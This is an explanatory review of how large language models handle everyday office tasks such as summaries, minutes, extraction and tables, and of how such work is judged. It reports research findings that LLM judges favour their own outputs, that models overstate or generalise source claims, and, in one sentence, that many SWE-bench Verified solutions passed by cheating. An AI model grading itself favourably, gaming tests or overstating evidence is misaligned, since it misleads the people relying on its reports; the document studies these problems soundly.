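# How large language models perform on everyday occupational tasks, and where they fall short

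## What is an everyday occupational task, and how is a model's work on one judged?

A large language model (or model) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to instructions. Office workers use models to summarise reports, draft emails, tidy up notes and sketch plans. Employers want to know which of these tasks they can hand over and how much checking the results will need. The answer depends on what counts as a task and what counts as doing it well, and researchers don't always measure these in the same way.

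On its own, a model only produces text. To open a file or search the web, it needs other software around it, which engineers call a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness sends the model a prompt, carries out the action the model proposes, feeds back the result and starts again. It also controls what information reaches the model, when checks run and when the work stops. Under the definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a chatbot's single reply is the simplest case, with one call and no tools. An agent's test score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a set of 50 coding tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% (one task) in one harness and 12% (six tasks) in another, though with so few tasks completed the exact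 ratio means little.

### How a job divides into tasks

An occupational task is a unit of paid work with a recognisable output, such as an invoice or a set of minutes, and a job consists of many such tasks. Most research on AI and work takes its list of tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The current release has 18,838 task statements and 1,016 occupation titles. Its *Task Statements* file separates core tasks, which have a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance rating of at least 3.0, from supplemental ones.

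O*NET OnLine, for example, lists 23 tasks for *Executive Secretaries and Executive Administrative Assistants*. Several are work with text, such as replying to routine correspondence, compiling and distributing minutes, and researching and preparing papers for a board. Others are at most partly text work, such as greeting visitors and deciding whether they may see the executive, or supervising other clerical staff. In the same entry, 53% of respondents rate being exact or accurate as "extremely important", which is relevant to what counts as a pass.

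Lists like this make work look tidier than it is. Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluations at Work* that two organisations may perform the same listed task in entirely different ways because they have different standards and procedures. The size of a task also depends on who or what does it. In *Configuration Work* (2025), a participant who worked in law found that what she had considered a single task was too unwieldy for a model, and participants generally had to split their work into pieces a model could handle.

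### Three types of task

*Sustainability via LLM Right-sizing* (Haase, Mendling and colleagues, 2025) sorts ten common office tasks by whether the model condenses the input, changes its form, or builds on it.

In an aggregation task, the model condenses or organises material it is given. The study has four examples: summarising a dense policy text, writing minutes from jumbled notes, pulling goals and deadlines out of a long email, and making a comparison table from loose product information. In a transformation task, the model changes the form, tone or format of a text but keeps its content. The study's two examples are rewriting a convoluted paragraph in a friendly version and a blunt one, and writing a formal and an informal email about the same situation. In a conceptual task, the model produces something new from a short brief: a daily schedule, an outline for a project proposal, a to-do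 list for an event, or the structure of a presentation.

Sorting tasks this way is useful because what counts as a mistake depends on the type. A summary has to leave things out, so it is judged on whether it left out the right ones. A rewrite should keep everything of substance, and a plan has to add things that were not in the brief.

Real assignments mix all three kinds of work. Suppose an assistant asks a model to turn notes from a product launch meeting into minutes that end with a proposed plan. The model has to leave out the chatter (aggregation), reword complaints about the printers for a formal record (transformation), and propose dates and an order of work that nobody at the meeting mentioned (conceptual work). The plan needs new dates, but a new date in the record of the discussion would be a fabrication. A model that handles each part well on its own may still mix them up, leaving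 a reader who wasn't at the meeting unable to tell which dates the team agreed on.

Some of the study's own tasks also fit more than one type. Haase and colleagues classify writing minutes as aggregation but describe it as "transforming" informal notes. Their comparison table is also an aggregation task, but it has to end with a recommendation, which is a small conceptual task. It seems best to treat the types as descriptions of what a task mostly requires.

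They also leave out a good deal of what people do with models. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, took tasks from a survey of Danish workers in 11 occupations, kept those on which ChatGPT promised large time savings, and grouped them into six capabilities. They then checked the grouping against the 100 most frequent tasks in a collection of over four million prompts to Claude. Weighted by use, technical assistance figured in 65.1% of the activity in those 100 tasks, reviewing work in 58.9%, generation in 25.5%, summarisation and information retrieval in 16.6% each, and data structuring in 4.0%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several capabilities.

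Summarisation is the same as aggregation, and generation is roughly conceptual work. Data structuring, such as Miller and Tang's example of converting a reference list from one citation style to another, is transformation. The two largest categories don't clearly fit any of the three types. The percentages count prompts, so they may overstate how many workers use AI for those two categories. An office in which everyone asks for one summary a day would have little effect on them. Miller and Tang cite a survey in which 88% of the employees who use AI at work hold non-technical jobs, and they suspect that software developers send more prompts for each piece of work.

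### Cognitive demand, length and specialist knowledge

Tasks of the same type can differ in difficulty. Summarizing a three-line email and summarizing the correspondence from a two-year contract dispute are both aggregation, but the second is harder. Researchers describe part of this difference as cognitive demand, meaning how much a task requires of abilities such as memory, reasoning, planning or understanding other people.

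Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, list 18 such abilities and rate how much a task demands of each from 0 to 5. A 0 means the task doesn't need the ability. Most adults could meet a level 1 demand and only a small minority could meet a level 5 demand, although the researchers treat those proportions as a guide, not a measurement. Each task therefore gets a profile instead of a single grade. For example, writing an email to turn down a long-standing supplier takes little planning but a fair amount of theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people believe and want.

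Demand in this sense is a property of the work, so it does not change when a new model comes out. Prunty and colleagues explain the advantage with the example of a high jumper. Someone who knows that a jumper can clear two metres can predict what will happen at three, but knowing only that the jumper cleared 85% of past attempts allows very little prediction without the heights of the bars. An average score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is likewise a poor basis for prediction unless one knows how demanding the tasks were.

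Tasks also differ in length. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) calls this volume and defines it by the time a fully competent person would need. Confirming attendance at a meeting by email takes less than a minute, summarizing a short memo in half a page takes one to ten minutes, and writing a ten-page technical manual with screenshots takes between 100 minutes and about 16 hours. The longest category includes checking more than 2,000 simple geography exercises, which takes several days even though no single step is difficult.

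Long tasks can look more demanding than they are because of how testers score them. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that is marked correct only if all ten answers are right. It is harder to pass than a single addition because there are more chances to slip, but it requires no more quantitative reasoning. A model may therefore fail it because of an occasional slip, even if it is not bad at arithmetic.

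Specialist knowledge is a third property, and Zhou and colleagues rate it on four scales (for the natural, social, formal and applied sciences), graded by the level of schooling at which people usually acquire it. Knowing what "plaintiff" means takes some legal knowledge and almost no reasoning, while seating six feuding directors at one dinner table takes reasoning and almost no specialist knowledge. The distinction isn't perfectly clear. Prunty and colleagues set aside the specialist skills that distinguish one worker from another, yet their 18 abilities include semantic memory, which is remembering facts. The three properties also tend to occur together. Across the 16,108 test questions that Zhou and colleagues rated, volume correlated strongly with the other demands. When a model fails on a long, technical, difficult document, the failure alone doesn't show which of the three caused it.

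### Five ways of judging the work

The cheapest way to judge a set of minutes is to have another model score it, often from 1 to 10, on criteria such as clarity and accuracy. An LLM judge can score thousands of outputs in the time a person needs for a few. *Self-Building Benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 agreed with the preferences of experts and crowds more than 80% of the time, but it also cites evidence that judges favour text written in their own style. Judges can also disagree with each other, as three did when Haase and colleagues had them score the same office outputs. Even when judges agree, those with the same blind spots as the model will miss the same mistakes.

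An employer would probably rather have someone who does the job judge the output. An experienced worker decides whether each output could be sent out unchanged, and the share that could is the rate of success without edits. Haase and colleagues describe much the same standard when they ask whether a worker could carry on "without major revisions, corrections, or risk exposure". An inattentive reviewer can miss errors, however. Minutes with a wrong budget figure read as smoothly as minutes with the right one, and only a reviewer who checks them against the notes will catch the mistake. A yes-or-no judgment also treats a clumsy sentence and an invented decision alike, though the first takes seconds to fix and the second could start a dispute. And since organisations do the same task differently, one reviewer may accept an output that another would reject.

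In a blind comparison, a grader sees a model's output and a professional's for the same brief, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one. This guards against prejudice for or against AI and measures the model against a human standard. But the result is only relative, so a model can win because the professional did poor work, and a narrow loss counts the same as a severe one. The grader may also recognize the model's output by its style. Public voting sites such as LMArena use a looser version, in which visitors choose between the outputs of two anonymous models. Haase and colleagues object that these votes aren't connected to a particular professional context and that the voters may be an unusual group. Neither output comes from a professional, so a win shows only that voters preferred one model to another.

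A rubric is a list of requirements for marking an output. For meeting minutes, it might require the names of those present, every decision, and an owner and deadline for every action. A person or an LLM judge can do the marking, so this method overlaps with the others. A rubric shows where an output fell short, but it misses anything that nobody thought to put on the list. For example, minutes could meet every requirement and still misrepresent the mood of a meeting that nearly ended in a resignation.

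A program can check work on a task that has a definite answer. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler had a model write practical exams for occupational tasks, each with materials, an answer key and a script to score submissions. If the answer key did not get full marks from the script, the model rewrote both, and after repeated failures the researchers discarded the exam. Such a script gives the same verdict every time, but the method covers little office work. Of 2,058 core tasks in business, computing and management occupations, only 149, or about 7%, allowed a credible exam using text alone and no tools. The check on the answer key is also limited, since it confirms only that the key and the script match, and the same model wrote both. Tests written for real software have missed errors too. Miller and Tang cite a finding that nearly a third of the solutions marked correct on SWE-bench Verified,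 a well-known coding benchmark, involved cheating or weak test cases.

All five methods usually evaluate a finished output. Lepine and colleagues argue that this misses much of how people work with models, because users go back and forth with a model over many turns, so the result also depends on their skill.

The same marks can also give very different overall scores, depending on whether the scorer averages them or counts a task as done only when the output meets every requirement. An output that meets nine of the ten requirements in a rubric scores 90% by the first method and 0% by the second. Ten such outputs still average 90%, though none is complete. The average is also 90% if nine outputs are perfect and the tenth is blank, but then nine can be used without changes. If the model meets each requirement nine times in ten and the misses fall at random, about 35% of outputs will be complete.

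Which figure matters depends on which requirement the minutes failed. If they lack a heading, a colleague can add it in a few seconds, and 90% describes the work fairly. But if they record approval for spending that the meeting turned down, meeting the other nine requirements matters little.

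## What did the comparison of aggregation, transformation and conceptual tasks find?

In April 2025, Haase and colleagues published a comparison of eleven models on ten office tasks. They mainly wanted to know when a small model, which an organisation can run on its own machines, is good enough to replace a large one that costs more and sends data to an outside company. They also compared the three types of task and found that models scored lowest on conceptual ones. Newer models have since replaced all eleven, so the scores describe an earlier generation. The finding about task types could still hold, since it concerns the tasks as much as the models, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published statistics suggest.

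### Ten prompts, one attempt each

Five of the models were proprietary: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other six were open-weight models small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics processor: Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-4, Meta's Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral-Nemo and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Every model got the same ten prompts.

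| Type | Task | What the model had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Summarising a complex text | One sentence, an executive summary and bullet points from a dense editorial policy |
| Aggregation | Meeting minutes | Participants, agenda, discussion and action items from jumbled notes |
| Aggregation | Extracting key information | Goals, deadlines and open questions from a long email |
| Aggregation | Comparison table | Features, pros and cons, prices and uses, then a short recommendation |
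| Conceptual | Time schedule | A day's plan that fits energy levels and meetings, with reasons |
| Conceptual | Project proposal outline | Title, goals, methods, timeline and budget from a short description |
| Conceptual | To-do list | Steps for an event, by phase, with suggested deadlines |
| Conceptual | Presentation plan | Title, slide structure and opening hook for a general audience |
| Transformation | Emails | A formal and an informal version for the same situation |
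| Transformation | Rewriting | Neutral, friendly and concise versions of a convoluted paragraph |

Each model attempted each task once, and the researchers deliberately didn't refine the prompts, to imitate an ordinary employee who types a request and accepts the response. That is a reasonable choice, but a single attempt can't show whether the result is typical of the model or unusually good or bad. Each task also used only one prompt, so the score for summarising measures only how well a model summarised one policy text.

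Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini) then scored every output from 1 to 10 on ten criteria. Five criteria cover general quality (usefulness, relevance, completeness, clarity and tone), and two cover facts (accuracy and freedom from hallucination, or invented content). The last three (ethical bias, political bias and censorship) hardly distinguish the models, since every model averaged at least 9.70 on each. This isn't surprising, since tasks such as writing a to-do list for an event leave little room for political slant. The models differed most on usefulness, where averages ranged from 8.05 for DeepSeek-R1 to 9.50 for GPT-4o.

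### High scores everywhere, lowest for conceptual tasks

The main analysis uses only GPT-4o's marks. The table below gives the averages as Haase and colleagues printed them and the prices they collected, in US dollars per million tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text). They had no price for Gemma-3, so they used Phi-4's. The table omits their Qwen price because it was for a different model from the one they tested.

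| Model | Overall | Aggregation | Conceptual | Transformation | Price, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.62 | 9.55 | 9.45 | 9.83 | 2.50 / 10.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.25 | 9.15 | 9.15 | 9.40 | 3.00 / 15.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.18 | 9.40 | 8.83 | 9.43 | 0.10 / 0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.16 | 9.05 | 9.13 | 9.25 | 3.00 / 15.00 |
| o3-mini | 9.14 | 9.15 | 8.80 | 9.48 | 1.10 / 4.40 |
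| Phi-4 | 8.98 | 8.60 | 8.83 | 9.33 | 0.13 / 0.50 |
| Gemma-3 | 8.92 | 8.85 | 8.73 | 9.15 | 0.13 / 0.50 (Phi-4's) |
| Llama 3.3 | 8.82 | 8.50 | 8.68 | 9.13 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 8.75 | 8.35 | 8.50 | 9.20 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.71 | 8.70 | 8.23 | 9.20 | 0.75 / 0.99 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 8.68 | 8.70 | 8.18 | 9.18 | 0.15 / 0.15 |

Every overall average is above 8.6, and less than one point separates the best model from the worst. The overall figure isn't the plain average of the ten criteria (for Mistral-Nemo that would be 8.95), so GPT-4o may have scored it separately.

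An analysis of variance attributed 26% of the variation in the 110 scores to the choice of model and 42% to the individual task. Of those 42 percentage points, 23 came from differences between task types and 19 from differences between tasks of the same type. A manager who knows only that a task is conceptual can therefore account for just over half of the variation that the individual task explains. The remaining 32% could come from particular models suiting particular tasks or from chance, and one attempt per task is not enough to tell which.

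Two tasks did not fit the pattern for their type. Summarising the policy text, an aggregation task, scored significantly lower than the other three aggregation tasks, both transformation tasks and the presentation plan. Haase and colleagues suspect that the length of the input was the cause. They report that planning a presentation, a conceptual task, scored significantly higher than the email, rewriting, minutes, extraction and comparison table tasks.

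With exceptions like these, ten tasks are not many to generalise from. The published test of task type treats the 110 outputs as independent and gives a p-value below .001. (A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if task type had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below .05.) But eleven attempts at the same prompt aren't eleven separate pieces of evidence about conceptual work. If the ten tasks count as the sample instead, the same published figures give a p-value of about .07, which only suggests that task type matters.

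### The averages by type don't match the task list

There is also a problem with the table. The task list has four aggregation tasks, four conceptual ones and two transformation tasks. GPT-4o's overall score should then be

(4 × 9.55 + 4 × 9.45 + 2 × 9.83) / 10 = 9.57,

but the printed figure is 9.62. That figure comes out only if "aggregation" is the average of two tasks and "transformation" the average of four:

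(2 × 9.55 + 4 × 9.45 + 4 × 9.83) / 10 = 9.62.

The second formula reproduces the printed overall score of all eleven models. The rounding also supports the second grouping. If each task's mark has one decimal place, the average of two tasks must have 0 or 5 as its second decimal, as all eleven aggregation scores do. A transformation score such as 9.83 can't be the average of two such marks. The reported share of variance fits the second grouping too. With two, four and four tasks, the printed averages give the published 23%, while the numbers in the task list would give about 15%.

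There are at least two possible explanations. The column headings for aggregation and transformation may be the wrong way round, or the researchers may have counted two of the aggregation tasks as transformation when they calculated the averages. That would be an easy mistake with a task like the minutes, which fits both types.

The average scores over the eleven models are 8.91 in the aggregation column, 8.77 in the conceptual column and 9.33 in the transformation column. Conceptual tasks are lowest whether or not the aggregation and transformation headings are swapped, but the order of the other two is unsettled because a swap would put aggregation first. The conceptual column is lowest by only a small margin. It has the lowest score for six models and ties for lowest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the other four (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Phi-4, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5) score lower in the aggregation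 column.

The follow-up tests also conflict with the table. Haase and colleagues report that conceptual tasks scored lower than aggregation tasks (p < .001) and transformation tasks (p = .012), with no significant difference between aggregation and transformation (p = .624). In the table, however, conceptual and aggregation tasks are only 0.14 points apart, and a gap between those two groups would typically vary by about 0.12 from chance alone. Aggregation and transformation tasks are 0.42 apart. Swapping the headings would explain the first p-value but not the other two. All three would make sense if p = .624 belonged to the smallest gap, in which case conceptual tasks scored significantly lower than only one of the other types and about the same as the other.

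Even the presentation result is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If the shares of variance and the conceptual column are right, planning a presentation can't have averaged much above 9.4. The four tasks in the transformation column average 9.33, and a lead that small would not be significant. Either the presentation result is wrong or the table sorts the tasks in yet another way.

Correcting the table would be simple, requiring only the 110 scores and the right labels, but the May 2026 revision has the same table. The Vienna University of Economics and Business still lists the study by Haase and colleagues as a working paper. Until someone recalculates the averages, the safest reading is that conceptual tasks scored somewhat lower than the other tasks taken together.

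### How close the small models came

The comparison of models doesn't depend on how the tasks are grouped. Haase and colleagues sorted the models by their averages on the ten criteria, using k-means clustering, a method that groups items with similar profiles, and set the number of groups at three. GPT-4o was alone in the first, the "premium all-rounder". The second, "competent and responsible", held both Claude models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini, Gemma-3 and Phi-4. The third, "limited but safe", held Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Nemo.

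The groups are the first model, the next six and the last four in order of overall score, although their names suggest different kinds of strength. The grouping explains 88% of the variance in usefulness, but the researchers acknowledge that the method picks groups to make such figures large.

Gemma-3 and Phi-4 reached the middle group despite being small enough to run locally. Phi-4 finished 0.64 points behind GPT-4o and 0.27 behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Gemma-3 trailed them by 0.70 and 0.33. Their usefulness scores, 8.65 and 8.60, were close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 8.70. On conceptual tasks, Phi-4 equalled Gemini 2.0 Flash. A million tokens of input plus a million of output cost $12.50 with GPT-4o and $0.63 with a hosted Phi-4, about a twentieth as much. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.50 but was available only through Google. These are list prices from early 2025 and not a guide to current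 ones. The researchers cite energy use estimates of 0.5 to 1.3 kilowatt-hours per million tokens but did not measure any of the models.

The study gives decent evidence that the two small models came close to the large ones in GPT-4o's marks, but very little about whether their work was "good enough" for an office to use. The gap between the second and third groups is small. Gemma-3, which the researchers recommend with some caution, scored only 0.10 points higher than Llama 3.3, which they advise against, both overall and on usefulness. One extra point on one of the ten tasks would raise a model's average by that much, and each model had only one attempt. The researchers' recommendations don't follow the scores either, since they advise against o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both outscored Gemma-3 and Phi-4. They also concede that no single score marks where work becomes adequate.

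### Three judges who disagreed

The researchers planned for three judges so that they could check the judges' marks against one another. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares the variation between the outputs with the total variation in the marks. If three judges agree that some outputs deserve a 3 and others a 9, the ICC is close to 1. If every output gets between 8 and 10 and each judge prefers different ones, the ICC is close to 0, because most of the variation comes from the judges. The ICC was below .50, which the researchers call bad agreement.

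The researchers found poor agreement among the judges but then relied on a single judge, whose marks are less reliable than that figure suggests. The ICC they used describes the average of three judges' marks, which is steadier than any one judge's. An ICC of .50 for three judges corresponds to .25 for one.

Part of the disagreement may only reflect how generous the judges were. Haase and colleagues chose a version of the ICC that requires judges to give the same marks, not merely to put the outputs in the same order. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both versions, because a gap between them shows that some judges are systematically more generous. Haase and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini gave very high marks across the board. If those two were just lenient, all three judges might still have agreed about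 which outputs were better, but we can't tell because only one figure was published.

They kept GPT-4o's marks because earlier studies had found that GPT-4o was close to human judgment and that the other two judges were weaker. GPT-4o may have been the right choice, but only human marks on these outputs could have shown which judge was right when they disagreed.

### Did GPT-4o favour its own work?

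GPT-4o came first when it was the only judge. Haase and colleagues reply that it did not rate itself disproportionately higher than the other two judges rated it. The generosity of those two judges weakens this defence. Suppose Gemini gives every model 9.6, while GPT-4o gives itself 9.6 and every other model 9.0. Both judges give GPT-4o the same mark, but only GPT-4o's marks put it ahead. A proper test has to compare each judge's marks for GPT-4o with that judge's marks for the other models.

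Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, built such a test. They collected 5,364 answers from nine models, had three trained people mark each one, and modelled an LLM judge's mark roughly as

judge's mark = leniency + β × human mark + γ (only if the answer is the judge's own).

Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human marks, and γ measures how much it favours its own answers. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and there is no difference in leniency. An answer that people mark at 0.5 then gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if it didn't. In the real data, γ was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both also favoured other models from their own companies. The effect was small, around 0.02 on a scale where most scores lay between 0.90 and 1. A crude conversion to a ten-point scale gives about 0.2 points, roughly half of GPT-4o's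 0.37-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A bias of that size would have narrowed the lead without removing it.

Other measurements of how much GPT-4o and related models favour their own output vary considerably. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found relatively little self-favouring when GPT-4o judged image captions. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), the smaller GPT-4o-mini preferred its own responses by 10 percentage points more than people did, after subtracting how much more unrelated judges preferred those responses than people did. The amount of bias evidently depends on the material, and nobody has measured it on these ten office tasks.

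Haase and colleagues also say that clear scoring criteria limited the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, give reason to doubt that. They had judges check requirements that a program can verify, such as whether a text avoids commas, which left no room for taste. Judges could still be over 50% more likely to mark a failed requirement as met when the output was their own. Having five judges from different companies vote reduced the bias but did not remove it. The bias was much worse when judges chose between two outputs than when they scored each alone, which favours the office study because GPT-4o scored each output alone.

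Newer models still favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 doctors' questions and then rank all eight answers. Every judge placed its own answer higher than the other seven judges placed it, by 1.22 places on average and by almost three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models' names were hidden, and revealing them changed little. Removing the scoring criteria didn't help either. The judges may be responding to a familiar style. An answer twice as long also ranked 1.31 places higher. Models judge their own work more fairly on tasks with definite answers. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), where programs could check how models used software tools, GPT-5.4 did not generally favour itself, although it overrated its own work on putting steps in the right order.

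GPT-4o may have been the best of the eleven models on office tasks even if it favoured itself as a judge. In the medical test, Claude Opus 5 favoured itself, but the panel as a whole still ranked it first by a wide margin.

GPT-4o's grading of the other models matters more for the comparison of task types. Haase and colleagues explain their method by saying that a strong judge will find output "similar to their own answers" more acceptable. They mean this as a reason to trust the judge, but it could also affect the three types unequally. There are only a few ways to list the deadlines in an email but many ways to outline a campaign. A sensible plan might lose marks because it differs from the one GPT-4o would have written, which would lower conceptual scores in particular. This can't fully explain the low conceptual scores, because GPT-4o also scored its own work lowest on conceptual tasks.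 But its conceptual score was 0.38 below its transformation score, while the average gap for the other ten models was 0.57.

Human reviewers could have shown how much of that gap was real, but no person checked any of the 110 outputs. The high accuracy scores don't make up for the lack of human review, since LLM judges can miss changes of meaning that a careful reader would catch. The researchers leave evaluation by human raters to future work.

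## How well do models condense and organise information?

Summarising scored lower than the other aggregation tasks in the comparison by Haase and colleagues, but a mark out of ten doesn't show what was wrong with the summaries. A model that condenses or organises a source can make four main kinds of error: it can leave out something important, add something that isn't in the source, credit a statement or a job to the wrong person or document, or draw a broader conclusion than the source supports. How much each error matters depends on the task. Omissions from a summary are often harmless, but an omission from a list of filing deadlines could lose a court case.

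### Summaries

A good summary keeps the main points and any limits on them. If a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in 80 men over 60, the summary can omit the dosing schedule, but it shouldn't generalise the result beyond that group.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models generalise a study's conclusions when summarising it. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of journal abstracts and the rest of full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people without any quantity, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries had one, and the number rose to 80 when the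 prompt also told it to avoid inaccuracies. Claude models stayed much closer to the originals.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise medical articles. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the original articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

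Some of these findings are less alarming than they sound, because the researchers counted changing "the drug lowered" to "the drug lowers" as a generalisation and didn't check whether the broader claims were true. Still, a user who asks for a summary of a trial isn't asking for a stronger conclusion than the trial reached.

Those models are now old, but newer ones also overstate what they read. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had seven systems write research reports with citations. For each main claim in a report, one agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for exceptions and counter-evidence. An LLM judge then scored the claim from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5, with 3 or more meaning materially misleading. On the largest of the four question sets, 27.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's claims were judged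 materially misleading, compared with 51.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 59.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93.4% for Gemini Deep Research. Severe cases, scored 4 or more, were rare for the first three systems but made up about a third of Gemini's claims.

Writing such a report is harder than summarising one document, because the system also has to find and read its sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. A judge given the results of a deliberate search for counter-evidence will probably also object to more than an ordinary reader would. In 2025 Claude models were the most careful and ChatGPT-4o was among the worst, but in the 2026 test OpenAI's models did best. An office that picked its model for faithful summaries in 2025 should probably test it again.

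Wrong attribution is a particular problem when a model draws on several sources. For the European Broadcasting Union's (EBU) *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems such as missing or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy issues. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, which the EBU puts down largely to poor sourcing.

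Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* puts the number of answers at more than 3,000 and calls them summaries in its title. But the assistants had to find the news before condensing it, so an out-of-date answer may result from the search. The 45% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well assistants summarise a report that someone pastes in.

### Minutes

Good minutes record decisions, owners and deadlines accurately enough for people to act on them. Attribution matters more here than in most summaries. If Priya offers to draft the budget and the minutes assign it to Tom, the budget may never get drafted. People also change their minds during meetings, so a model working through the transcript could easily record a proposal as agreed even though the group later dropped it.

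Governments have tried using models to write minutes and summaries, and staff seem to like the results. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) lists these among the tasks where Microsoft's Copilot helped most clearly. British civil servants built a tool called Minute, which transcribes meetings and uses a model to write them up. According to *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries*, early users spent an hour less on the minutes of a one-hour meeting, and the UK government has since had 25 councils try it. But time saved and staff approval don't measure how often the minutes got a decision wrong.

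*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest thing to an error rate. It tested models on transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which players improvise a game of Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. As in a long meeting, the players wander off the subject, return to things they discussed hours earlier and sometimes revise what happened after the fact. Fans of the show have recorded its dice rolls and spells by hand, so questions about them have known answers. On single episodes, GPT-5 scored about 59 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 51.

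Most of these questions are about counts and statistics, which minutes seldom need, so the scores probably understate how well models write minutes. The models are also from 2025. But a model that miscounts the spells players cast may well miss decisions in a meeting too.

### Facts and deadlines

A good extraction gives the right value for everything the user asked for and indicates when the source has no answer. Models have become very good at finding one clearly stated fact, the simplest version of the task. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, ran GPT-5.4 on RULER, a benchmark made up largely of facts hidden in long texts. The model scored 0.954 out of 1 with 10,000 tokens of text and the same with 320,000 tokens, or roughly 240,000 words.

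Real files are harder because the same fact can appear several times with different values. A contract may give a delivery date that two later letters changed. Wisedocs' *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* describes a test built around this sort of difficulty. The company works with medical records for insurance claims, and its test has ten invented patients, each with 50 to 150 visit summaries. The easy questions ask for facts such as the date of an injury. Harder ones ask for the most recent work status, or for the longest gap in treatment, which requires comparing every pair of consecutive visits. Some questions have two parts, one of which the record doesn't answer, and the model must say that the information isn't there. Wisedocs added these questions after seeing models invent plausible clinical details.

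The test also separates wrong answers from incomplete ones. Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* classes an answer that gives three correct facts but omits a crucial fourth as accurate but incomplete. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs 60 of the hardest questions three times each and publishes the results as *MLCR-AA*. In November 2026, the highest score for accuracy was 98.9%, by GPT-6.2 Sol, and the highest for completeness was 64.8%, by Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest share of answers that were both accurate and complete, at 43.9%. The best models now rarely say anything false about a patient's record, but they often leave out something that belongs in the answer.

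The completeness standard is strict, however. The LLM judges require every step in the reference answer's reasoning and similarly detailed supporting evidence, and many of the 60 questions call for interpretation as well as facts. An answer could fail and still be useful to a claims handler. The judges are also inconsistent. Even after Wisedocs rewrote their instructions to fix this, the Claude and GPT judges agreed on accuracy only 62.3% of the time, up from 12.9%. In August, Wisedocs reported 86.1% completeness for Claude Opus 5, far above the best score on the November leaderboard, so scores from different dates aren't comparable.

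Models do better on a more general test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, in which they have to find and combine information in documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The best model, Kimi K3, scores 88.7%.

Experts, like models, don't extract everything from a paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared the answers that models and three experts gave to questions about cancer research papers. The models' answers overlapped with each other about as much as the experts' answers overlapped with each other.

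This result needs some caution because the judge, GPT-5, was also one of the models tested. The comparison with the experts was more mixed for errors in how the papers presented their results. GPT-5 found only one of the four errors that the human evaluator found, but also three that the evaluator had missed. For this kind of work, a model may be more useful alongside a human reader than in place of one.

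### Tables, and accounting for every item

To fill in a table, a model has to repeat extraction for every row and column. A good table includes every item, uses the same units throughout each column and has blank cells where the source gives no answer. Typical errors are a missing row, a guess in a cell that should be blank, and a correct price next to the wrong product. Guesses are hard to spot because they look the same as values copied from the source.

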